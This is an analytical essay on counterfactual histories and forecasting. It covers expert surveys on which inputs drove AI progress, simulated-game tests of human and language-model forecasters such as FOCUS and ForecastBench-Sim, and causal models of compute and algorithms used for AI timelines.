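They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools by their views of China's intentions and capabilities. They summarised each school in an 800-word essay, cut the essay to 80 words, and translated it into numbers. For example, they estimated that the most worried school saw an 80 per cent chance that China had become more aggressive and a 70 per cent chance that it would match American military strength. They put the least worried school's figures at 30 and 10 per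 cent.

The researchers then changed the past in four ways. The United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to improve its defences, took a harder line in the dispute over the Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each school and each altered past, they estimated the chances of five futures:

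- China lashes out militarily within ten years
- China gains a large technological lead
- China reaches military parity with the United States
- China runs into unexpected economic trouble
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit

Four schools, four pasts and five futures gave 80 new forecasts to compare with the original 20.

Most of the forecasts barely moved. In the case the researchers discuss most, greater Taiwanese defence efforts lowered the most worried school's estimate that China would lash out from 39 to 32 per cent. Assuming no wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lowered the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan by only 3 percentage points. No likely future became unlikely. Scoblic and colleagues tentatively suggest that the supposed turning points in the relationship were not turning points, and that hawks and doves may have been arguing about decisions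 that mattered little.

In such a model, one should expect a large change of mind about the present to make a much smaller change to the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the most worried school thinks China has a 45 per cent chance of lashing out if it has become more aggressive and 15 per cent if it has not. With an 80 per cent chance that it has, the forecast is $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.39$. To lower the forecast by 7 points, to 32 per cent, the school's belief that China is more aggressive would have to fall by about 23 points, to about 57 per cent.

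The method may also leave out part of the effect. In the pilot, an altered past changes the future only by changing a school's view of China's present intentions and capabilities. But a better-defended Taiwan might deter an attack even if China were just as hostile and strong, because the attack would be more likely to fail. If the model doesn't include Taiwan's strength as a separate factor, it will underestimate the effect of a stronger Taiwan.

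Whether 7 points is a small change is also debatable. The researchers say it is within the margin of error of the original forecast, but a 7-point drop would remove almost a fifth of the estimated risk of Chinese military action, and a government might spend a great deal to achieve that.

More seriously, the experts did not supply any of the 80 forecasts. Scoblic and colleagues used interviews and published writing to estimate what each school believed, then estimated how those beliefs would change. They acknowledge that they may have misread the experts, since people mean different things by words such as "likely". They suggest working more closely with members of each school and having more people interpret the experts' writing. Until someone does this, the apparent agreement between the schools could come partly from having the same three people answer for all of them.

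The researchers also consider that experts might reject the forecasts because the experts "disagree with themselves". Simple statistical models often outperform expert judgement, so a net built from an expert's beliefs might forecast better than the expert. But that finding comes from comparisons with known outcomes, and here nobody knows the outcome. It would be easier to test whether the experts disagree with themselves, by asking them for all the probabilities directly and comparing their answers with the net's.

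Scoblic and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people asked to change the past tend to undo something abnormal. This may explain why the experts chose the supposed turning points even if they mattered little. The events that mattered more may have been ordinary ones whose effects spread slowly. The history of AI has many abnormal events to undo, such as the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The falling price of computing may have mattered far more, but it happened gradually over decades.

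### Half the researchers, half the compute

A survey of AI researchers has asked about exactly such gradual causes. The research organisation AI Impacts first ran it in 2016 and asked participants to imagine that only half as much of some input had gone into AI over the past decade. For researcher effort, the question suggested imagining 500 researchers of the same quality in place of 1,000. Participants then estimated how much less progress there would have been. Each of them answered for three of five inputs, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives these results:

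| What was halved | Median loss of progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 64 |
| Effort on training datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Funding | 40% | 68 |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The losses add up to 210 per cent, but this is not the unpacking effect, because each loss comes from a separate imagined world and the inputs overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and computers. In the 1962 case, peace and war excluded each other, so their probabilities had to add up to 1.

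The answers do conflict with the conventional model of AI progress, though. In that model, the contributions of algorithms and compute are added together when measured in powers of ten, so halving one removes half of its contribution. The losses from halving each separately must then total 50 per cent, but the two medians total 100. Perhaps the researchers thought that a shortage of either algorithms or compute also limits what the other can contribute. Or perhaps many of them wrote 50 because the question was about halves.

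The question about computing is also hard to interpret. Researchers had to judge what would have happened if computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 in ten years instead of the stated 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Computing would then have been four times as expensive at the end of the decade. If laboratories' budgets had stayed constant, this would have cut the growth in compute roughly in half on that scale. But if budgets rose so fast that compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach uses for recent years, having a quarter as much compute would have put AI only about a year behind, a loss of a tenth of the decade's progress. So two researchers who agree that compute is all that matters could answer 50 and 10, depending on what they assume about spending.

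In October 2023, AI Impacts asked about the same inputs again, putting the questions to some of the 2,778 researchers it surveyed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants again expected the largest loss from a slower fall in computing costs. Algorithms, which had tied for the largest loss in 2016, were now among the inputs with the smallest. But participants thought that all five inputs had contributed substantially, and Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

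That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because many participants seem to have misread the questions. For every input, far more people than expected answered 0 per cent, meaning no progress would have been lost, or 100 per cent, meaning all of it would have been. It is hard to believe that halving the number of researchers would have prevented any progress in AI for ten years. Some participants may have given the share of progress that would remain instead of the share that would be lost, so that 100 meant no effect.

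If so, the problem extends beyond the extreme answers, where it is easiest to see. Someone who thought that 80 per cent of progress would remain and wrote 80 would appear to expect a loss of 80 per cent. Only an answer of 50 means the same thing on either reading. A mixture of the two readings would also pull the results for different inputs closer together, which could produce the evenness that the researchers thought significant.

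Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a later version of the paper in a journal in October 2025. They moved these results to an appendix, kept the warning about misunderstanding and dropped the remark about cheap computing.

The problem may be that imagining a decade with half of one input and everything else unchanged is hard in the middle of a long survey. AI Impacts took care over its questions. According to its *FAQ* on methods, it had test participants think aloud while answering so that it could find and fix confusing questions. Respondents did not avoid what they found difficult either, since on average 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

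The way a question describes the future can also greatly change the answer. As a group, the participants in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Before answering about all occupations, participants had estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of almost 70 years, but they think considering specific examples may have contributed.

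If it did, detail had the opposite effect from the one in the missile crisis experiment. Each example of violence adds a way for the crisis to end violently, since one kind is enough, while each example of a job adds a possible obstacle to full automation, which requires every job to be automated. A counterfactual history can involve both effects. Forecasters who list the many ways AI development could be slower without OpenAI may overestimate the chance of a delay, and those who list everything that has to go right for another company to take OpenAI's place may underestimate the chance of a replacement. Both errors would make OpenAI seem more important.

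AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with almost identical questions, and wrote in an FAQ posted on 31 October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". A new round could show whether researchers' views of compute and algorithms have changed, but not whether those views are right, because nobody has seen a decade of AI with half the researchers.

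## Counterfactual forecasts scored in simulated worlds

Nobody can check a counterfactual forecast by rerunning a decade of AI with half the researchers, but a computer game can be replayed with one condition changed. Suppose an empire in the game builds its capital beside a river and later conquers its neighbours. A researcher can go back to the first turn, remove the river, let the computer play the game 1,000 more times and count the empire's victories. If the empire wins 300 times, its chance of winning without the river was about 30 per cent, so a forecast of 50 per cent was off by about 20 percentage points.

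The researcher can then score the forecast by its squared error, $(f-q)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $q$ is the true probability. In this example, the error is 0.04. If the researcher scores the forecast against a single rerun instead, the score also depends on chance. The average Brier score is then $(f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, so even a perfect forecast of 30 per cent would average 0.21.

Arguments about real history can't be checked this way. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. As Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015*, conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no. The answers followed politics so closely that the question could have been used to measure ideology.

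### IARPA's FOCUS programme

Intelligence analysts often draw lessons such as "we would have avoided this failure if we had checked our assumptions". When IARPA set up a programme to study such claims, it acknowledged in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that little research had measured their accuracy. The programme's basic question was how history would have changed if someone had acted differently on a particular date. According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations.

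One of these was Civilization V, a game in which empires explore, trade and fight. Tetlock, who took part in FOCUS, said in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the game, like the real world, is complex and partly random, and that its early events shape later ones.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes one question, for which forecasters received a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca had become the strongest power by turn 500. They had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. They could also run 50 practice games with six civilizations each, which gave them 300 examples. Before reading the report, the economist Ezra Karger counted how often each outcome occurred in those examples.

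Such reruns estimate something slightly different from Pearl's three-step method, which keeps the original background conditions, including luck. If each rerun draws new random events, the Inca's actual success matters only as evidence about lasting conditions, such as the map. Someone imagining AI without OpenAI must likewise choose whether to keep the luck that led Google's researchers to the transformer in 2017 or let it vary.

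Four teams competed in the first round. The control group was made up of students training to be intelligence analysts. Karger's team, from the Good Judgment Project, was made up of "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2 per cent in earlier tournaments on world events. They finished 0.6 standard deviations above the control group. A team from the research firm Raytheon BBN finished 0.37 above it, and one from Charles River Analytics scored about the same as the students.

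These results show that some people can judge counterfactuals better than others, but they are weak evidence that a method can be taught. Good Judgment chose its forecasters for their records, and Raytheon BBN recruited from the public but kept only those who did well enough on intelligence and personality tests. Either team might have beaten the students without any special procedure. The comparison with students also doesn't measure how close anyone came to the right answers.

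### A procedure for teams of three

Raytheon BBN and its partners developed a procedure called IMPACT. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, describes a competition in which teams of three used IMPACT for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six about each of three changes to a simulated game.

Participants first studied the background material and looked for similar cases. They then wrote a causal model with at least five factors, giving the direction and size of each factor's effect, and made a first forecast. Finally, they discussed disagreements with their teammates and revised their forecast.

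The earlier forecasts were still useful after members revised them. Including both in the team's average improved its score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average of the members' answers. This can happen because the two forecasts err in different ways. If the true probability is 50 per cent and someone says 70 at first and 40 after discussion, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, but the average of the two forecasts, 55 per cent, has a squared error of only 0.0025. Widmer and colleagues add that the participants had already done most of their analysis before the first forecast, so it was more than a guess.

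This improvement of 0.0066 was the largest that the researchers report among ten ways of combining answers. Giving more weight to people whose teammates rated their confidence highly made the result worse by 0.0034. The researchers don't report the teams' overall scores, so readers can't tell whether 0.0066 is a large or tiny share of the error. The best of ten methods may also owe part of its lead to chance.

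The comparison can't show whether it helps to write down a causal model first, because every team did so. That question is the more important one for someone writing a history of AI.

Little else about the accuracy of FOCUS forecasts is public. IARPA's page on the finished programme says it improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no figure. IARPA credits a related programme, which combined human and machine forecasts, with a 10 per cent gain in accuracy. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* announced a $4.5 million project to help analysts consider several paths instead of one, but the first-round result shows no sign that it helped.

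### Observing a change and making one

Karger later helped build a similar test for language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The test includes questions about what would happen if someone changed something in the game, which are easy to confuse with questions about what usually accompanies such a change.

Suppose $X$ means that a civilization becomes a republic and $Y$ means that it later has a large treasury. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the share of republics that have a large treasury. $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ is the share that would have one if an outsider turned civilizations into republics regardless of their circumstances. The two differ if rich civilizations are more likely to become republics in the first place. In this invented example, half the civilizations start rich and half start poor:

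| Starting position | Share that become republics | Chance of a large treasury as a republic | Chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Poor | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Four-fifths of the republics started rich, so $P(Y \mid X) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$. The same calculation for the other civilizations gives 0.30, so republics seem to have a 40-percentage-point advantage. If an outsider made every civilization a republic, half would still have started rich, so $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. Preventing them all from becoming republics would give 0.45. Becoming a republic therefore raises the chance by only 10 points.

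The same mistake is easy to make about AI companies. Those with the most chips also tend to pay the highest salaries, so giving a weaker company the same number of chips would probably help it less than a comparison between the companies suggests.

### A republic and 500 gold

Lee and his co-authors gave language models a report on a game at turn 60. They then copied the saved game, changed it and let the computer play on. One change turned a civilization into a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. Because the change came at the moment of the forecast, the models had to predict the effect of a present action. FOCUS forecasters had to work out how a change at the start would have altered a history they had already seen, which is harder.

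Nine models each made one forecast before learning of the change and another afterward, and the researchers compared both with the outcome in the altered game. The second forecast was better on average for every model, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A forecast can improve by that much and still be very poor. If a model raises its estimate from 30 to 34 per cent and the event then happens, its Brier score improves by 0.054 to 0.436, which is still much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would get.

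Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition changed the government, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question. The researchers take the difference between the two conditions as a sign that the model was reacting to the content of the change and not merely to the word "if".

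Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the score. For an event with true probability $q$, the unavoidable part of the expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. That leaves at least 0.11 for the model's own error, equivalent to forecasts about 33 percentage points from the true probabilities. However, each altered game ran only once, and an unusual war in one game could have made many forecasts wrong at once. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations.

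They also gave the task to ten members of the public, who answered 24 questions about the future of two unaltered games. The group's average forecast had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. People who know little about a game may therefore do no better than chance even when it is unaltered, though ten people is a very small sample.

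### A thousand replays

In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger test, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They tested 24 models and replayed each saved game 1,000 times, which removes most of the luck from the scores.

In Freeciv, the models were given a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose three cities, and could then revise their forecasts. This tests $P(Y \mid X)$, since nobody interfered with the game. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the revisions were often too large or too small, and on average the forecasts were no better afterwards.

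The squared error after the revision averaged 0.119. A forecaster who had known the true probabilities beforehand and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the original game, although some was unavoidable because the report left out the map and other details. A historian of AI may likewise understand what OpenAI's absence would have changed and still err by misjudging how likely the chatbot boom was to begin with.

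Another part of the test used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Models had to predict how many more people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. Opus 4.5's failure may therefore be weak evidence about newer models.

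When there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report. A short calculation with roughly the right causal structure can evidently outperform most language models.

### Simulated histories of real countries

Lustick and Tetlock (2021), in *The simulation manifesto*, want to simulate real politics in this way. They argue that neither deep knowledge of one country nor statistics on many can prepare governments for rare events such as surprise attacks. In their view, governments need to know what their policies would do under different conditions, and the best way to find out is to simulate history many times with different starting points, chance events and theories of cause and effect.

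Lustick's team simulated a large number of interacting people and groups to advise the US government on Bangladesh before that country's election. University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"* explains that the team treats the actual course of events as one sample from many possible ones. The team also built a model of Syria to estimate how civilian casualties between 2011 and 2014 would have changed if, among other things, the United States had retaliated against the Syrian government in 2013.

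*Reaction* (2021), a commentary in the same journal, welcomes the use of simulations but finds little new in the proposal, because researchers had been running large sets of simulations under varied assumptions since the early 1990s, a practice called exploratory modelling. It also argues that the share of simulated histories with some outcome is not the outcome's real probability, because the share depends on which assumptions the modeller tries and how often.

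This is a serious problem for simulations of AI development. Suppose a modeller simulates 1,000 histories in which compute stops growing. Half assume that better algorithms keep raising capability, and half assume that better algorithms soon stop helping without more compute. AI then stalls in about 50 per cent of the histories. If the modeller uses the second assumption in only 100 of the 1,000 histories, the figure drops to about 10 per cent without any new evidence about AI.

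*Reaction* also doubts that a Brier score can validate such a model, because several different models can reproduce the same past and because a country, unlike a game, is open to outside influences that the model omits. It proposes judging models by their usefulness for planning instead. One example is an energy-market model that produced no high oil prices for 2010 to 2020 under any of the conditions its builders tried, contrary to what people at NATO expected. But Brent crude averaged more than $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013. If *Reaction* describes the result correctly, a planner could have found the model very useful and still been badly misled.

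### From games to the history of AI

Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to expect people who get good at reasoning about simulated worlds to do better in the real one. The superforecasters' success in FOCUS is encouraging, but it shows that skill at forecasting real events carries over to games, and FOCUS depended on skill from games carrying over to real events. Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on the earlier tournaments, told Quartz he was sceptical because people who overcome overconfidence in one subject can remain overconfident in another.

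Some errors seem to carry over from simulated worlds to the real one. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, they exceeded the language models' 75th percentile 56 per cent of the time at 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases, where the figure was 82 per cent at 20 weeks ahead. A simulation can therefore reveal a systematic error, such as underestimating growth, that may also affect forecasts of AI. The researchers have not yet tested whether practice in simulations corrects it.

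Knowledge of how the world works is harder to carry over to AI. Civilization's rules are fixed, and FOCUS forecasters could learn them from practice games, online forums and teammates who played. Outside knowledge could still mislead them. The psychologist Barbara Mellers said that epidemiologists who tried to predict a simulated epidemic in FOCUS were "way off", although they knew the kind of model behind it. People disagree about the rules that govern AI development, and there are no practice games to learn them from.

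Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of a simulator's rules to test whether forecasters can infer them, which would be closer to the historian's task. But a single history can fit more than one set of rules, as it does with compute and algorithms. Forecasters could not then find the right set through practice alone, and would also need to run experiments inside the simulated world.

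## What a counterfactual history adds to a forecast

Imagining how AI would have developed without the transformer gives a forecaster no new data, but it might still make a forecast more accurate. The forecaster might discover that their beliefs contradict one another, or learn which input a causal model depends on. They might also identify an experiment or archival record that would distinguish between rival models.

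### Beliefs that do not fit together

Suppose a forecaster believes that American chip controls have put Chinese laboratories two years behind, and also that a worldwide cap on compute would hardly slow AI because researchers would find better algorithms. If better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips under a worldwide cap, they should have done so in China too. Chinese laboratories could even learn from better-equipped American ones, which nobody could do under such a cap. The forecaster has to give up one of the beliefs or find some other difference between the two cases.

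Finding the contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong. If the controls did set China back two years, a forecaster who keeps the belief about ingenuity and lowers the estimate of China's delay will be consistent but wrong about both.

There is a little evidence on whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied old forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. If the risk in each five-year period is a constant $f$, the risk over $T$ periods is $1-(1-f)^T$, so a 10 per cent risk over five years becomes 41 per cent over 25. They report that specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other participants and also followed this formula more closely. But they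 found no significant link between expertise and closeness to the formula in their regression, so the study is only weak evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate.

Counterfactual questions can also reveal disagreements between people who make the same forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the state has a 20 per cent chance of surviving and a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb if it does. If they were asked how likely North Korea would be to build a bomb if it were certain to survive, the first would answer 90 per cent and the second 20. Similarly, two AI forecasters who expect human-level AI in the same year may disagree about how AI would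 have developed in a past decade with half the growth in compute. If they do, they will probably also disagree about the effect of a cap on compute.

### Running a model with a different past

Some forecasters write their causal models as equations, so they can change an input and recompute the rest. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of AI and the economy with three linked parts. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Effective compute determines how many work tasks AI can do, and the automated work raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Users can change the returns on research and the limits on hardware, among other inputs. Someone could explore a past with slower progress in algorithms by starting the model in 2017, lowering the return on software research and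 comparing the result with an ordinary run.

*GATE* would handle some histories badly. It treats progress in algorithms as a single quantity, which, according to its documentation, misses improvements whose benefit varies with the scale of computing. Removing the transformer would therefore carry the same penalty in 2018 as in 2025. *GATE* also assumes that spending is set by a planner who maximises the value of future consumption and, in the basic version, has perfect foresight. Such a planner would respond to a chip shortage far better than the companies of 2017, which didn't know that larger models would be worth building. An optional setting that adds uncertainty about how much compute automation requires would help with this.

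The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when AI will automate AI research. The December 2025 version extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to replace a company's programmers. It then estimates how soon AI would match the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group runs the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

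Someone could halve the growth of compute after 2020 in this model and see how far the dates move. If they move by several years, the forecast depends heavily on compute, and a forecaster who uses the model should expect a cap on compute to have a large effect. In most of the group's runs, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, but compute still matters because researchers in the model need it for the experiments that improve the software.

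The AI Futures Project also describes an unplanned example of how a model's forecast changes with its inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of the same kind, originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with the newer figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Knowing that the new inputs moved the forecast by about a decade is useful whether or not the model is right.

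### Why a good fit is not enough

A model's answer about an altered past can change whenever its builders revise the model. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". Its 2025 revision moved its date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, within about three months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added two other ways to estimate the date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, because, they explained, nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation.

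The largest surprise came in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's research was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

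They responded by keeping only the runs that matched the estimate. In those runs, the middle date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. This filtering resembles the first of Pearl's three steps, inferring the background conditions. Someone could then produce a counterfactual history that starts from the real one by lowering the compute in earlier years of the remaining runs and recomputing them.

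But if a version of the model gives an event a 4 per cent chance, only about 40 of 1,000 runs pass the filter, and these may match the event for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure and reached no firm conclusion. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate they matched, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

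Two models can match the real history perfectly and still give different results for the altered one, as the two models of a compute freeze did. A forecaster can express that difference in years of delay. Suppose that compute actually grew fourfold a year for five years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. In one model, efficiency triples only when compute quadruples, while in the other it triples every year regardless of compute.

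| Model | Growth in effective compute, real past | If compute had only doubled each year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency depends on compute | 249,000-fold | 500-fold |
| Efficiency does not depend on compute | 249,000-fold | 7,800-fold |

After five years, the altered world is 2.5 years behind the real one in the first row and 1.4 years behind in the second. A forecaster would need evidence to choose between the models, either from a laboratory that had less compute or from an experiment on how the value of an improvement changes with scale.

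### What one experiment can change

Counterfactual histories can help a forecaster find such an experiment. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a five-year freeze on compute would more than halve efficiency gains, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. The forecaster gives equal chances to a compute-bound model, in which efficiency gains need growing compute, and an ingenuity model, in which they mostly don't. If the chance of more than halving the gains is 80 per cent under the compute-bound model and 20 per cent under the ingenuity model, the forecast starts at 50 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative.

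The forecaster now imagines a past without the transformer and asks whether AI would have fallen further behind as training runs grew. That depends on whether the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale. If efficiency gains need growing compute, many of the important ones are probably of this kind, so the forecaster gives a growing lead a chance of 80 per cent on the compute-bound model. On the ingenuity model the chance is 30 per cent. If an experiment then finds that the lead does grow, the probability of the compute-bound model becomes

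$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73.$$

The forecast about the freeze rises to $0.73 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.2 \approx 0.64$, or 64 per cent.

If the experiment had found no growing lead, the probability of the compute-bound model would have fallen to 22 per cent and the forecast to 33 per cent. Before seeing the result, the forecaster should give a growing lead a probability of 55 per cent. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.55 \times 0.64 + 0.45 \times 0.33 \approx 0.50$, the same as the original forecast. Imagining the experiment therefore gives no reason to change the forecast. Anyone whose forecast has changed after writing a counterfactual history, without looking anything up, has either corrected a mistake or let the story persuade them without new evidence.

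The calculation also shows which histories are worth studying. Suppose that, under both models, there is a 70 per cent chance that another company would have released a popular chatbot by the end of 2023 if OpenAI had not existed. Even a definite answer would then leave the forecast at 50 per cent. The LSTM is therefore a better subject for a forecast about compute, although people argue about OpenAI far more.

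Gundlach and colleagues did find a growing lead, but they had to extrapolate far beyond the models they trained. A cautious forecaster might assume that such an experiment would report a growing lead 90 per cent of the time if there was one and 30 per cent of the time if there wasn't. The chance of their result is then 78 per cent under the compute-bound model and 48 per cent under the ingenuity model, so the forecast rises only to 57 per cent.

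Someone who knew about the experiment when choosing the 50 per cent starting point shouldn't raise it at all, because they have already used the evidence. Knowing the result can also distort the 30 per cent figure, since a supporter of the ingenuity model may claim to have expected the result all along and raise the figure to 70.

### The record of such forecasts

There is little evidence on whether writing counterfactual histories makes real forecasts more accurate. The track records of other forecasting methods give some idea of how hard it would be to improve on those methods.

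In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Participants badly underestimated AI progress on four questions, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7 per cent, and AI experts had given them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025.

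Across all the subjects, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. A forecaster who uses an alternate history of AI should therefore check that the resulting forecast is better than one made by extending the current trend. But the rules did well partly because many trends persisted, and a compute cap is an attempt to break a trend. A trend line can't show what the cap would do without some assumption about what produced the trend.

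The tournament also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmark results is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about the effects of a slowdown.

Tetlock and colleagues waited longer to learn the outcomes. The nuclear forecasts date from 1988 and 1997, and those about borders from 1997. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, but not on borders, where they scored 0.097 against 0.092. The samples were small. In 1997, for example, only 11 of the 34 forecasters counted as specialists in proliferation.

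The researchers then rescored the old forecasts as if history had gone differently, to measure how much the specialists' success depended on the course events took. Nobody had made the forecasts with the altered conditions in mind. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage on proliferation would have been slightly larger. But the specialists had given nuclear war a lower chance than the non-specialists had, which made them more accurate because no such war happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists.

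The same check would be worth making on AI forecasters. Someone who predicted slow progress in 2022 looks foolish now, but may have reasoned well if the investment that followed ChatGPT was unlikely. The forecaster would have to show that it was unlikely, since this is easy to believe after a forecast has failed.

Another problem is that a conditional forecast can't be tested unless its condition is met. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on that research, Poast argues that a good theory predicts what will happen if something else does. His example is John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central European powers did not fight one another. Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate", but "untested" would be more exact, because its condition was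 never met. Similarly, a forecast that AI would stall under a compute cap can't be proved wrong if nobody imposes one.

Past-dated questions are a better test of forecasting method. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes 1,907 questions whose answers are already known. An AI forecaster gets a date in the past and a search engine that returns only web pages from before that date. Its forecast can be scored immediately. FutureSearch found that systems ranked in a similar order on these questions and on live ones.

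This removes hindsight in a way no human volunteer can, provided the AI did not learn the outcomes during training. Researchers could also test the effect of counterfactual histories directly by giving the same questions to two copies of one system and having only one work through a counterfactual history first. The experiment would need many questions. When FutureSearch compared its best system with a rival on 1,810 questions, the difference in error was 0.010, give or take about 0.003. With 200 questions about AI policy, the uncertainty would be about three times as large, so the experiment would not detect a modest benefit.

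The result would apply to AI forecasters, and people might respond differently. The questions would also be about what actually happened next, and a system could get better at answering them without getting better at judging what would have happened otherwise.

We can eventually check a scenario about the future against events, but we can't check a counterfactual history this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. Yet by November 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Comparing the scenario with events showed that it was too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

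### Planning a slowdown

Strategists can reply that they have to decide before the evidence is good. They can add that every strategy relies on counterfactuals anyway, so the practical choice is whether to state them openly or leave them unexamined.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2024 workshop where RAND and the Long Run Institute tried out a way to use history in planning. The 12 participants, who included business leaders, policy experts and two former members of Congress, received scenarios in which AI had helped people to flourish by 2045. They worked backwards to explain how the world had got there, a method called backcasting. They then heard about earlier technologies that displaced workers, produced stock-market bubbles or created monopolies, and revised their accounts.

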